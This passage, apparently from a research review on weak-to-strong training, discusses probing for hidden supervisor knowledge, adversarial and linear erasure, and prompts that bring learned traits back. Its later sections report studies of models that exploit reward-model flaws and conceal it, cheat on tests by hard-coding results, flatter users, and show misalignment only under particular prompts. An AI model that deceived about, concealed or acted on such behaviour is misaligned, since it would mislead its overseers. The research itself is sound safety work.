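To test this, they train a linear probe in one context and apply it unchanged in the other. On prompts that mention Alice, the truth and the model's upcoming answer are the same, so a probe that learns to predict her labels could be decoding either one. The two differ on prompts that mention Bob, so if the probe still gives the correct answer there, it was decoding the truth.

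Mallen and Belrose score how well the probe separates true statements from false ones, on a scale where 0% matches the model's own output for Bob and 100% matches its output for Alice. The best method, which uses the model's activations on each statement once with "true" appended and once with "false", scored 89% on average. Its scores on individual datasets ranged from 71% (modular arithmetic) to 98% (judging whether one sentence follows from another), apart from two that exceeded 100%. Such scores can arise when the model does almost equally well for Alice and Bob, because the probe's improvement over the Bob output is divided by the very small gap between the two.

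A harder version trains the probe only on Alice's easy questions and tests it on Bob's hard ones. A person who can check only simple cases is in a similar position. The best method still recovered 75% of the gap. In the experiments on addition, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 in this test, compared with 0.89 for the model's own output on Alice's hard questions. Probes did worse when Mallen and Belrose trained models on a mixture of 13 prompt formats. The same probe then scored 0.74, although the models answered about as well as before. This concerned them because the mixture is the most natural of their set-ups.

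So far this is more evidence of hidden truth, as in the 78% experiment. The reverse transfer is closer to evidence of supervisor knowledge. A probe learns to predict Bob's labels from the model's activations on prompts that mention Bob, and is then applied to prompts that mention Alice, where the model answers correctly. For addition, Mallen and Belrose report that when Alice and Bob disagree about a statement, these probes tended to predict Bob's label rather than the model's output. A linear probe could therefore decode what an error-prone labeller would have said even while the model gave the right answer.

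The probes transferred less well in this direction than in the other when Mallen and Belrose used a fixed rule to pick the earliest layer where a probe works nearly as well as it ever does on its own training context. Taken alone, that would favour the chameleon hypothesis. They reject this reading and attribute the difference to the rule, because the probes transferred about equally well in both directions in most middle layers. In later layers, their supervised probes often followed the model's output instead. That is plausible, since the last layers prepare the answer, and a researcher who probed only those layers could therefore miss Bob's labels.

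The reverse transfer could also occur if the probe reads the truth and reverses it. In the addition data, a quarter of the statements are true only for Alice, a quarter are true only for Bob, and half are false for both. Where Alice and Bob disagree, Bob's label is the opposite of the truth, so a reversed truth probe would look like a perfect probe for Bob on those statements. Across all statements, it would reach an AUROC of about 0.67 on Bob's labels, because it would rank the statements Bob calls true above a third of the others and level with the rest.

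The statements that are false for both Alice and Bob can be used to test whether the probes for Bob simply detect reversed truth. If they did, they would classify these statements as true and always disagree with the probes for Alice. With logistic regression, the standard form of linear probe, the probes for Alice and Bob agreed on 78% of these statements. The probes for Bob must have detected something more specific than reversed truth, though reversed truth may still have had some influence because the agreement was incomplete.

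These results all concern decodability. Mallen and Belrose also intervened along the probes' directions, reflecting the activations to the opposite side of their average, and measured the effect on the model's answers for Bob. Directions from the difference in average activations had much more influence than directions from logistic regression, which they say corroborates earlier findings by Marks and Tegmark (2023) and by Zou and colleagues (2023). The influence was fairly small in the middle layers, where truth transferred best. They left for future work a test of whether changing the representation of Alice's knowledge affects the answers for Bob. A test of hidden supervisor knowledge would instead change Bob's label inside the model while it answers for Alice.

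Quirky models were also trained to give both sets of answers, with the name in the prompt indicating which set to use, so training rewarded them for keeping Bob's labels separate from the truth. A weak-to-strong student is trained on one set of labels, with no sign of which ones are wrong, and nothing rewards it for keeping the supervisor's view separate from the truth. Bob's rule for addition is also a single, simple mistake. A model that had never trained on Bob's labels might still detect that a sum is off by one in the first digit, so attributing the reverse transfer to training would require a control model. Mallen and Belrose doubt that their result extends to every persona a language model can imitate, because the activations have limited capacity. They expect that in most contexts a base model would not keep a separate representation of what a particular celebrity knows.

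One proposed experiment is much closer to weak-to-strong training. It would fine-tune a model on more natural feedback, such as human preferences, with no cue in the prompt about whether a label is reliable. Researchers would then use probes to catch answers that reproduce a labelling error from the training data. To find supervisor knowledge that the answers do not show, the experiment would need a second probe that looks for the labelling error on questions the model gets right.

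## Do penalties and erasure remove what a student knows about its supervisor?

A developer can try to remove what a student knows about its supervisor in three ways. A penalty on outputs discourages answers that reveal the supervisor's label. A penalty on activations discourages the student from encoding that label. Erasure leaves training unchanged and edits the trained student's activations.

A penalty on outputs cannot target knowledge that the outputs do not show. The toy student's activations hold both the truth, *t*, and the supervisor's label, *s*, but its answers depend only on *t*. A student that holds only *t* gives the same 1,000 answers, so any penalty computed from the answers is the same for both students, and removing the unused *s* requires acting on the activations. A penalty on outputs could still stop a student from revealing *s* in another output, such as a confidence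 report that drops wherever *t* and *s* disagree.

### Training against an adversary

The usual penalty on activations involves a second model, the adversary, which trains alongside the student. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, set out the standard form. Let *h(x)* be the student's activations on question *x*, *c* its readout and *a* the adversary. The student learns from labels *y*, the property to hide is *z*, and *L* is the cross-entropy loss:

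$$\text{adversary:}\quad \min_{a}\; L(a(h(x)),\, z)$$

$$\text{student:}\quad \min_{h,\,c}\; L(c(h(x)),\, y) \;-\; \lambda\, L(a(h(x)),\, z)$$

Training improves the adversary's predictions of *z* while changing the student's activations to make those predictions worse. The weight λ sets the trade-off between making *z* harder to predict and keeping the student accurate on *y*. A single update can train both models if it reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before passing it back to the student.

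In weak-to-strong training, *y* is the supervisor's label, but the right choice of *z* is less obvious. The table shows the best accuracy a powerful adversary could reach in the toy example, depending on what it must predict and what the student's activations contain.

| What the adversary predicts | No activations | Only *t* | Only *s* | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's label | 50% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
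| Whether the supervisor is wrong | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| The same, when told the supervisor's label | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| The supervisor's label, on 400 balanced questions | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Hiding the supervisor's label on every question is a poor objective because it penalises the student for knowing the truth. The penalty also contradicts the first term of the training objective, which rewards the student for predicting the label. If λ is 1 and the adversary has the same form as the readout, the two terms cancel.

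A training objective that penalises a student only for representing whether the supervisor is wrong doesn't penalise it for representing the truth, but it doesn't penalise a pure simulator either. A pure simulator represents only *s*, the supervisor's answer, and not when that answer is wrong. It also fits the weak labels perfectly, so it scores better on this objective than a truthful student.

Giving the adversary the supervisor's label as an extra input makes this worse. A truthful answer differs from the label exactly where the supervisor is wrong, so an adversary that sees both can identify every error. The truthful student then gets the largest possible penalty, while the simulator gets none because its answers always match the label. The adversary therefore must not receive the label.

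The last row uses the balanced set from the tests of use, in which half the questions are supervisor errors. The truth does not predict the label on this set, so the penalty applies only to students that hold *s*. Dropping *s* raises the student's loss on the weak labels by 0.722 bits per question and the adversary's loss by 1 bit. A student that holds only *t* therefore scores better than a simulator if λ is above 0.722.

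Both the balanced set and the error labels require correct answers, so a developer can build them only from questions that someone can check. The developer could instead train the student directly on those answers. The penalty adds something only if removing supervisor knowledge on checked questions also removes it on unchecked ones, which is hard to confirm without correct answers. Labelled errors are also scarce, and the penalty might make those few undetectable in the student without removing the general pattern behind them.

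### The 2022 prize proposal

People have proposed this kind of penalty for eliciting latent knowledge since early 2022, when the Alignment Research Center, which published the original problem, offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. The center's *ELK prize results* describes one group of proposals for training a reporter that is not useful for working out what the human will believe. A human simulator has to contain some model of human beliefs, which a direct translator needs less, and another system should be able to use that model.

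The organisers list three ways to measure this:

- Train an auxiliary model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations.
- Measure how much one has to change the reporter before it predicts human behaviour well.
- Look for structural similarities between the reporter and a model known to predict people accurately.

The first of these corresponds to the adversary above. All three need a definition of "predicting human behaviour" that differs from "reporting well", because people are often right. The balanced set is one way to separate the two. The organisers suggest predicting people's answers to questions they are unsure about, or their estimates of their own uncertainty. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor's confidence would be a convenient target because using it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But the supervisor is likely to be less confident on hard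 questions, so a penalty based on confidence might also remove the student's knowledge of which questions are hard.

The organisers objected that training could produce a simulator in a form the adversary cannot read. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, even a disguised simulator could be simpler than a translator, and training might favour it. The adversary would then fail whether training had produced a translator or a disguised simulator, so its failure would not distinguish them. For this reason, the proposals received honourable mentions rather than full prizes.

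The objection is a worst-case argument. It shows that a penalty cannot guarantee a translator, but not that ordinary training would often produce a disguised simulator. It also applies less to a student if imitating the supervisor is not much simpler than answering correctly. That may be the case for a large student with a small supervisor, since the larger students in the 2023 experiments copied fewer errors.

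### When the adversary fails but a new classifier succeeds

Elazar and Goldberg tested adversarial training on small recurrent networks that read tweets. The networks predicted whether a tweet was positive or whether it mentioned another user, with a penalty meant to hide the author's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimates based on location and wording. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time for every attribute.

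After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race from the sentiment model's activations had fallen to 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the model and trained a new classifier on its activations, using the same architecture and data as the adversary. The new classifier reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on a fresh set of tweets.

| Task | Hidden attribute | New classifier, no penalty | New classifier, with penalty | Task accuracy, before and after |
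|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

The adversaries' accuracy was around 50% in all four cases. The penalty removed more than half of the new classifier's advantage over guessing in the first case, but less than a fifth of it for gender.

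One possible explanation is that the adversary had to keep adapting as training changed the activations to defeat it, while the new classifier trained on fixed activations. Elazar and Goldberg found that a new classifier could also recover race from the tweets used in training, with 62.2% accuracy, which rules out the explanation that training had hidden race in those tweets but not in others. They also found that tweets whose authors' race was consistently easy to predict tended to contain rarer words, which may have received too few updates for training to remove the signal.

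Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five at once lowered a new classifier's accuracy at recovering race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the sentiment task. The problem was worse when Elazar and Goldberg made race correlate with sentiment in the training data, which is closer to the case of a student whose supervisor is usually right. A new classifier then recovered race with 60.6% accuracy after the standard penalty. Of the variants that still let the model learn its task, only the set of five adversaries lowered this accuracy, to 58.6%, and with some of the others it was as high as 70%.

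These numbers are from 2018, and transformers have since replaced networks of this kind, but recent studies of erasure still check the result by training new classifiers after the edit. A developer who penalises a student should check the same way, because the adversary's accuracy is weak evidence of what another probe could find.

### When the adversary fails but the model uses the property

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, describe a further problem. When the property to remove is correlated with the task, a classifier trained to predict the property may rely partly on features of the task. They prove that this can happen even if the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. It happens because common training methods tend towards a boundary with a wide margin, which is the distance from the boundary to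 the nearest example, and using task features can widen it.

A variant of the toy student shows how much damage this can do. Suppose *t* is still +1 or −1, but *s* is stored as ±3 on half of the questions, including all of the supervisor's errors, and as ±1 on the rest. A probe that reads only *s* predicts every label with a margin of 1. A probe that gives *t* and *s* equal weight also predicts every label, and its margin is √2, or about 1.41, so wide-margin training chooses it. Deleting the direction it reads replaces *t* with

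$$t' = \frac{t - s}{2}$$

On the questions where *s* is ±1, *t* and *s* are equal, so *t′* is 0 and the student has to guess. On the other 500, *s* outweighs *t*, and the sign of *t′* is always the opposite of the supervisor's label. The student didn't use the supervisor's labels before the edit, but it now gives the opposite answer on all 500 of these questions, including the 300 that the supervisor got right.

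Kumar and colleagues show that adversarial training can fail in a similar way. In their example, a model predicts a person's profession from two numbers, one for profession and one for gender, which it first combines into a single number. One combination ignores gender and another mixes it in. Both predict profession perfectly, and the adversary can't predict gender from either one better than chance (50%). But mixing in gender gives a wider margin for profession, so the model learns to use gender.

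The proofs assume linear layers on top of fixed activations, with separate features for the task and the property. Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments on four datasets, one of them synthetic. As the correlation between the task and the property grew, repeated linear removal destroyed more of the task features, until the main classifier did no better than chance. After adversarial training, most models contained about as much information about the property as models trained without a penalty.

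An adversary that performs at chance is not evidence that the supervisor's label has stopped influencing the student's answers. A developer would need to measure that influence separately, by intervening on the label or by counting how many of the supervisor's known errors the student copies.

### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) erases a property from a model's activations after training, without an adversary. It computes the edit directly from the averages and covariances of the activations. After the edit, no linear predictor of the property can do better than a constant guess under any convex loss, such as cross-entropy or squared error.

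They prove that this guarantee holds exactly when the average activations are the same for every value of the property. With a linear predictor and a convex loss, suppose each example's activations are replaced with the average for all examples that share its value of the property. This never raises the average loss. If those averages are all equal, the predictor then receives the same input every time, so it can do no better than a constant. Of the many edits that make the averages equal, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance.

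In the toy example, *t* and *s* each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They agree on 80% of questions and disagree on 20%, so their covariance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. LEACE subtracts from each number the part that a linear function of *s* can predict, which is 0.6*s* for *t* and all of *s* for itself:

$$(t,\; s) \;\rightarrow\; (t - 0.6s,\; 0)$$

| Questions | *t* | *s* | First number after erasure |
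|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +1 | +1 | +0.4 |
| 100 | +1 | −1 | +1.6 |
| 100 | −1 | +1 | −1.6 |
| 400 | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |

When the supervisor's label is yes, the first number is +0.4 on 400 questions and −1.6 on 100, so it averages 0. It also averages 0 when the label is no, so the guarantee holds, and the best linear probe under cross-entropy gives every question a probability of 50%.

But a nonlinear probe could recover everything the edit removed. The sign of the first number still gives the truth, so the student's answers are unchanged. The number's size is 1.6 where the supervisor is wrong and 0.4 where the supervisor is right, so the sign and size together give the supervisor's label on all 1,000 questions.

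Even a linear score can still carry information after erasure, because the guarantee covers convex losses and accuracy is not one. Predicting the supervisor's label from the sign of the first number gives 80% accuracy, the same as before the edit, because the sign is the true label. The AUROC of that number is 0.64, above the 0.5 expected by chance. A test that uses accuracy or AUROC can therefore detect some information about the supervisor's label even when the erasure meets its guarantee.

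Later layers of a network are nonlinear and could rebuild the label from what remains after erasure. Belrose and colleagues therefore also apply LEACE to the input of each layer in turn, fitting each edit to the activations that the earlier edits produce. They suggest building this constraint into training, but leave open whether a network would then encode the property nonlinearly.

### Erasing the label or only the errors

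*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a gap like the one between 0.4 and 1.6 is unavoidable. Suppose a property is correlated with the task, and an edit hides the property from linear probes over the whole dataset. If the average activations still differ between the task's answers, a linear probe can still read the property within the examples for at least one of those answers. For a student, the task's answer is the truth and the property is the supervisor's label. Among questions whose true answer is yes, a threshold between 0.4 and 1.6 picks out every supervisor error.

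He and colleagues propose an alternative called TC-LEACE, which removes the linear signal within each group of examples that share a task answer. In the toy example, the result is

$$(t,\; s) \;\rightarrow\; (t,\; 0.6t)$$

The activations now encode only the true answer. They still predict the supervisor's label with 80% accuracy, because the supervisor is usually right, but they no longer reveal its errors. This is much closer to what a developer would want, but fitting the edit requires the true answers, as the adversary did.

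Results on real activations are less clear. He and colleagues tested both methods on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the property to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat the condition. The table gives AUROC scores. The first row shows how well classifiers that also receive the diagnosis detect a tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

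| What the classifier detects | Before erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, given the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the guarantee requires. But better classifiers could still detect the tube after either edit. TC-LEACE's main advantage was that it damaged the linear probe for the collapsed lung much less than LEACE did.

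The toy example suggests why LEACE did so much damage. In that example, LEACE moves the 800 questions that the supervisor got right from 1 to 0.4, closer to the point where the answer changes, and moves the 200 it got wrong further away. With some noise in the activations, a student would start to get questions wrong that its supervisor answered correctly. Similarly, LEACE made collapsed lungs harder to detect in patients with a tube than in those without one.

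He and colleagues also tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using four image models. Nonlinear classifiers still recovered the erased attribute, with average AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90. TC-LEACE's advantage appeared mainly for strongly correlated pairs, and over all 85 pairs it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A competent supervisor's labels are strongly correlated with the truth, so the X-rays are probably a closer comparison than the faces.

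### The cost of nonlinear erasure

Hiding a property from nonlinear classifiers is much harder than hiding it from linear ones. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a property from all nonlinear classifiers without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data were generated. Recent methods destroy less of the other information, at least when hiding a property from the classifiers that researchers have tried.

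In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) look for a smaller set of directions along which the activations have the same distribution for every value of the property, and delete the rest. Matching whole distributions is much stricter than matching averages. Keeping fewer directions hides more of the property but also loses more of the other information in the activations. They tested this on BERT's activations for about 400,000 short biographies, trying to hide each person's gender while preserving their occupation.

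In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress the activations and another to reconstruct them from the compressed version plus the person's gender. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the compressed version and gender. Because the second network receives gender separately, the compressed version can omit it but must keep everything else.

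| Activations of the biographies | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM, an earlier method | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM, an earlier method | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 50 directions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, 150 directions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

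The first six rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger and the last from Simai and colleagues, who may have used different classifiers, so small differences between the last row and the others mean little. But the improvement is large. With gender accuracy close to chance, Simai and colleagues' method lost about 6 points of occupation accuracy, compared with about 24 for FaRM and 29 for KRaM. In their own comparison, the previous best method kept only about 61% occupation accuracy at the same level of erasure, even though it used occupation labels and theirs did not. Erasure was less complete for other language models. With LLaMA activations, for example, their method kept about 81% occupation accuracy but left gender accuracy at around 63%.

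Simai and colleagues prove that their method hides the property from every classifier if the reconstruction is perfect and the compressed version is fully independent of the property. Ordinary training guarantees neither condition. They also assume that the information worth keeping is independent of the property, and note that if the two are entangled, it is impossible to preserve all of one while erasing all of the other.

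A supervisor's label and the truth are linked in this way, so hiding the label completely would limit the student's accuracy. In the toy example, if the activations were fully independent of the label, the student would have to answer "yes" equally often whether its supervisor said yes or no. But the true answer is yes on 80% of the questions where the supervisor said yes, and on only 20% of those where it said no. A student that answers "yes" half the time in both groups must be wrong on at least 30% of each, and no other rate gives a lower average error. So its accuracy could be at most 70%, below the supervisor's 80%. LEACE preserves all of the truth in this example only because it does not fully hide the label.

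Hiding the label only among questions with the same true answer avoids this problem in the toy example. He and colleagues recommend a nonlinear method with this kind of target when nonlinear classifiers are a concern, but they do not provide one.

### Why complete removal is impossible

A student has to read a question before it can answer, so some of its activations must preserve the question's text. If the supervisor always answers that question the same way, those activations also determine the supervisor's label, and no penalty or edit can prevent every possible probe from recovering the label from them. A probe that recovers it might have to be as complex as the supervisor, but such a probe is plausible in weak-to-strong training because the supervisor is a small model.

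Later layers can discard information, and a final layer that held only *t* would reveal nothing about the supervisor's errors beyond what the truth implies. But a student that has to explain its answer or respond to a follow-up question needs much more information than the answer, and any of that information might help predict the errors. If the supervisor were wrong on all the long questions and right on all the short ones, hiding these errors from every probe would require removing information about question length from the student. If the supervisor instead made mistakes about one historical period, it would require removing information about which questions concerned that period.

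A more realistic goal is to make the supervisor's errors no easier to decode from the student than from a control student trained on different labels. The test would use new probes, the same number of labelled errors for both students, and questions not used in the penalty or the edit. Even if the student passed, further training might bring the information back. Making the errors harder to decode than they are from the control student could be harmful. In the earlier example of hard and easy questions, difficulty alone predicted the supervisor's errors with an AUROC of about 0.73. Pushing the AUROC below that would mean removing information about difficulty, which the student needs to report how confident it should be.

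## When can a later prompt bring unused supervisor knowledge into the answers?

Fine-tuning determines which information a student uses to answer prompts like those in its training. But the prompt is part of the input, so a new prompt can change the student's answer to the same question even if its weights stay the same. Supervisor knowledge that survives penalties and erasure could therefore affect the answers again with no further change to the student.

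Suppose the toy student, whose activations hold the truth, *t*, and the supervisor's label, *s*, answers by the sign of

$$t + c\,s$$

where the prompt determines *c*. Under the training prompt, *c* is 0, so the student gets all 1,000 questions right and flipping *s* changes nothing. Under a prompt that sets *c* to 2, *s* always outweighs *t*, and the student repeats all 200 of its supervisor's errors. Interventions under the training prompt cannot reveal this, because they only measure the effect of *s* when *c* is 0.

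A prompt might raise *c* by asking for the supervisor's answer, by resembling the context in which the student learned the labels, or by including examples that contain the supervisor's errors. The name "Alice" or "Bob" in the prompt raised *c* in Mallen and Belrose's models, but those models were trained to respond to the name, unlike an ordinary weak-to-strong student.

### Asking for the supervisor's answer

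The most direct prompt is a question such as "What would this grader say?" A student that can report its supervisor knowledge should predict the grader's labels better than a control student. The score has to cover all 1,000 questions, because a student that always named the opposite of the true answer would predict all 200 errors but get the other 800 labels wrong. A student also has to score above 80%, which it could get by always naming the true answer.

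A student that fails this test may still have the knowledge. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking a model for harmful behaviour often failed to produce it, possibly because the model refused. The best of ten rewordings, which asked the model to play a villainous adviser, worked better.

Training can also teach a model to deny what it knows. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit made-up flaws in a reward model, a model that scores answers during training. One flaw was a preference for answers that mention countries' populations, even where they are irrelevant. Those researchers had also trained the model never to admit to exploiting the flaws. The model's knowledge of the reward model is similar to supervisor knowledge, except that the model uses it in its answers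 and only conceals it when asked about it.

Dietz and colleagues trained a second persona into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can switch on and off. The main model answers with the adapter off. They then switch it on and add an instruction to review the answer honestly, and the second persona writes a review ending in a pass or fail. They trained this persona on reviews by a stronger model, which had seen the main model's answers to each task under both a neutral prompt and one designed to cause misbehaviour. None of these training examples contained the made-up flaws.

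| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, adapter off | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Second persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Second persona, original activations kept | 78.0% | 91.5% |

The model flagged nothing when it received the review instructions without the adapter, so the prompt alone did not bring out the knowledge. Ordinary Llama never learned about the flaws, so its 46.1% shows how much a reviewer can detect from the text. The second persona's advantage over ordinary Llama may partly come from practice at reviewing. But the persona's reviews often named the specific flaws, and in many cases it could list them even in an empty conversation, which practice at reviewing would not explain.

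In the most accurate version, the adapter is also active while the model rereads its answer, so the second persona doesn't work from the same activations that produced the answer. Keeping the original activations lowered detection to 78.0%. With different training data, the version that kept them detected 96.6% but passed only 78.0% of clean answers. Each result comes from a single training run and the best of two to four instructions. The adapter adds trained weights, so the experiment shows what a model can report after some extra training rather than what a prompt can extract. A student's failure to predict its supervisor's errors even with a trained second persona would be stronger evidence that it lacks the knowledge than a failed direct request.

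### Inoculation prompting

Most of the evidence on prompts that resemble the training context comes from inoculation prompting, which two groups described in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction asking for an unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave it out when they use the model. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never answered new questions in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to capitalise instead, the model still often answered in Spanish but mostly not in capitals.

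They also used the technique against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more broadly. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour on three datasets, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, studied flawed oversight, which is closer to weak supervision. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. The test data reversed this pattern, so relying on the training pattern lowered accuracy. Describing the training pattern in the training prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy.

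In another experiment, they trained Qwen-2-7B only on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding the expected result. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems than before training. Small changes in wording could matter a lot. On a maths task that taught a model to agree with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond". However, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake on a rebuilt version of this task.

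Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on a training answer's score has magnitude 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that answer. If the instruction raises *p* from 0.01 to 0.9, the gradient's magnitude falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out more of the behaviour before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. The explanation is incomplete, however, because in the fifth case, the Qwen-2-7B experiment, inoculation worked even though no instruction produced any cheating before training.

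Riché and Warncke (2026) give another reason in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Training with the same prompt throughout, even an arbitrary one, can make a model show what it learned only when that prompt is present. On this account, the model learns the trait but shows it only in a familiar context, so bringing the instruction back should restore the trait. If the instruction instead left the model with little to learn, bringing it back should have no more effect than using it on a model trained without inoculation.

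### When the instruction returns

Wichers and colleagues compared models trained with and without inoculation when the test prompt asked for the unwanted behaviour.

| Model | Behaviour requested | Effect of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Cheating on tests | More cheating |
| Llama 3 8B | Scoring by ambiance | More reliance on ambiance |
| Qwen 2 7B | Cheating on tests | No significant difference |
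| Mixtral | Cheating on tests | No significant difference |
| Gemma 2B | Agreeing with the user | No significant difference |
| Qwen 2 7B | Insulting replies | Fewer insults |

Only two of the six models had become more responsive to the request. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters, and that part of this benefit remained when the instruction was present.

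In other models, the inoculation instruction brought the trait back almost every time. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in that format, the model answered Hitler in 31% of replies. They then trained ten models under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of these answered Hitler in at most 1% of replies. With it, the rate averaged close to 100% over the nine models in which inoculation had worked. This fits Riché and Warncke's account, since the trait was stronger under the training instruction than in the model trained without inoculation.

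The prompt did not have to match the training instruction to bring back the name. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced it in up to 90% of replies from some models and in none from others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought it back at substantial rates. With a different training instruction, the trait returned only under very similar prompts.

For a student, the most worrying triggers are requests for honesty. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring out broad misbehaviour in models inoculated on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could too, but not in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

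A similar effect can occur without special instruction in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, including one about being bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. If a supervisor's errors all concern one historical period, a student might likewise repeat them when a prompt merely mentions that period.

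### Which prompts act as cues?

A prompt's similarity to the training instruction in wording or meaning only partly predicts its effect. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared activations instead. They trained Qwen models under the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction on five datasets of harmful advice. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with a malicious-assistant prompt.

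For each test prompt, the researchers measured how similar the activations just before the model's reply were to the average activations on the training examples. The table gives the rank correlation between each of two kinds of similarity and how strongly the prompts brought back the trait.

| Trait | Model size | Similar activations | Similar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
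| Misaligned answers | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Kwon and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so the similarity may accompany the trait's return without causing it. The similarity could still help a developer choose which prompts to test on a student, and measuring it requires only the training prompts and the student's activations, not the correct answers.

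Training choices also affect how easily a trait returns. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. When that instruction was present at test time, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Riché and Warncke found that rewording the instruction during training weakened the trait's link to any particular wording. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) leaves the instruction out of the 5% of examples known to be clean. Giving those examples varied ordinary prompts reduced unwanted behaviour more, on average, than giving them all the same prompt, though results differed between experiments.

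According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has reported using inoculation prompting on two deployed models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier results from Anthropic's production training, where inoculation reduced misalignment by 75 to 90%, but those tests left out the training instruction. In a reinforcement-learning experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still cheated on 23% to 45% of coding tasks, depending on the test prompt, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without inoculation and tested under its training prompt.

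Tan, Wichers, Dubiński and their colleagues did not train on a weaker model's genuine mistakes, so applying their results to supervisor knowledge is an extrapolation. Ordinary weak-to-strong experiments also use the same format for training and test questions, so a student that had learned to repeat its supervisor's errors only in that format would already repeat them in the test. The errors are more likely to go unnoticed if a developer trains in one format and tests in another, because they could disappear in the test and return when a user's prompt resembles the training data.

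A developer could use inoculation to produce the toy student on purpose, by training it on the weak labels with the instruction "Give the answer this grader would give" and then asking for the truth without that instruction. If this worked, the student would learn the supervisor's errors but keep them out of its ordinary answers. It might still repeat those errors whenever a prompt mentioned grading.

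### Examples that contain the supervisor's errors

A prompt can also demonstrate the supervisor's labels without naming their source. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven language tasks by giving student models five examples labelled by a weak supervisor, followed by a new question. The students did worse with these examples than with five correctly labelled ones. The largest students still did about as well as, or better than, students fine-tuned on the weak labels, but fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally worked better than prompting. The smaller students did poorly with examples in the prompt.

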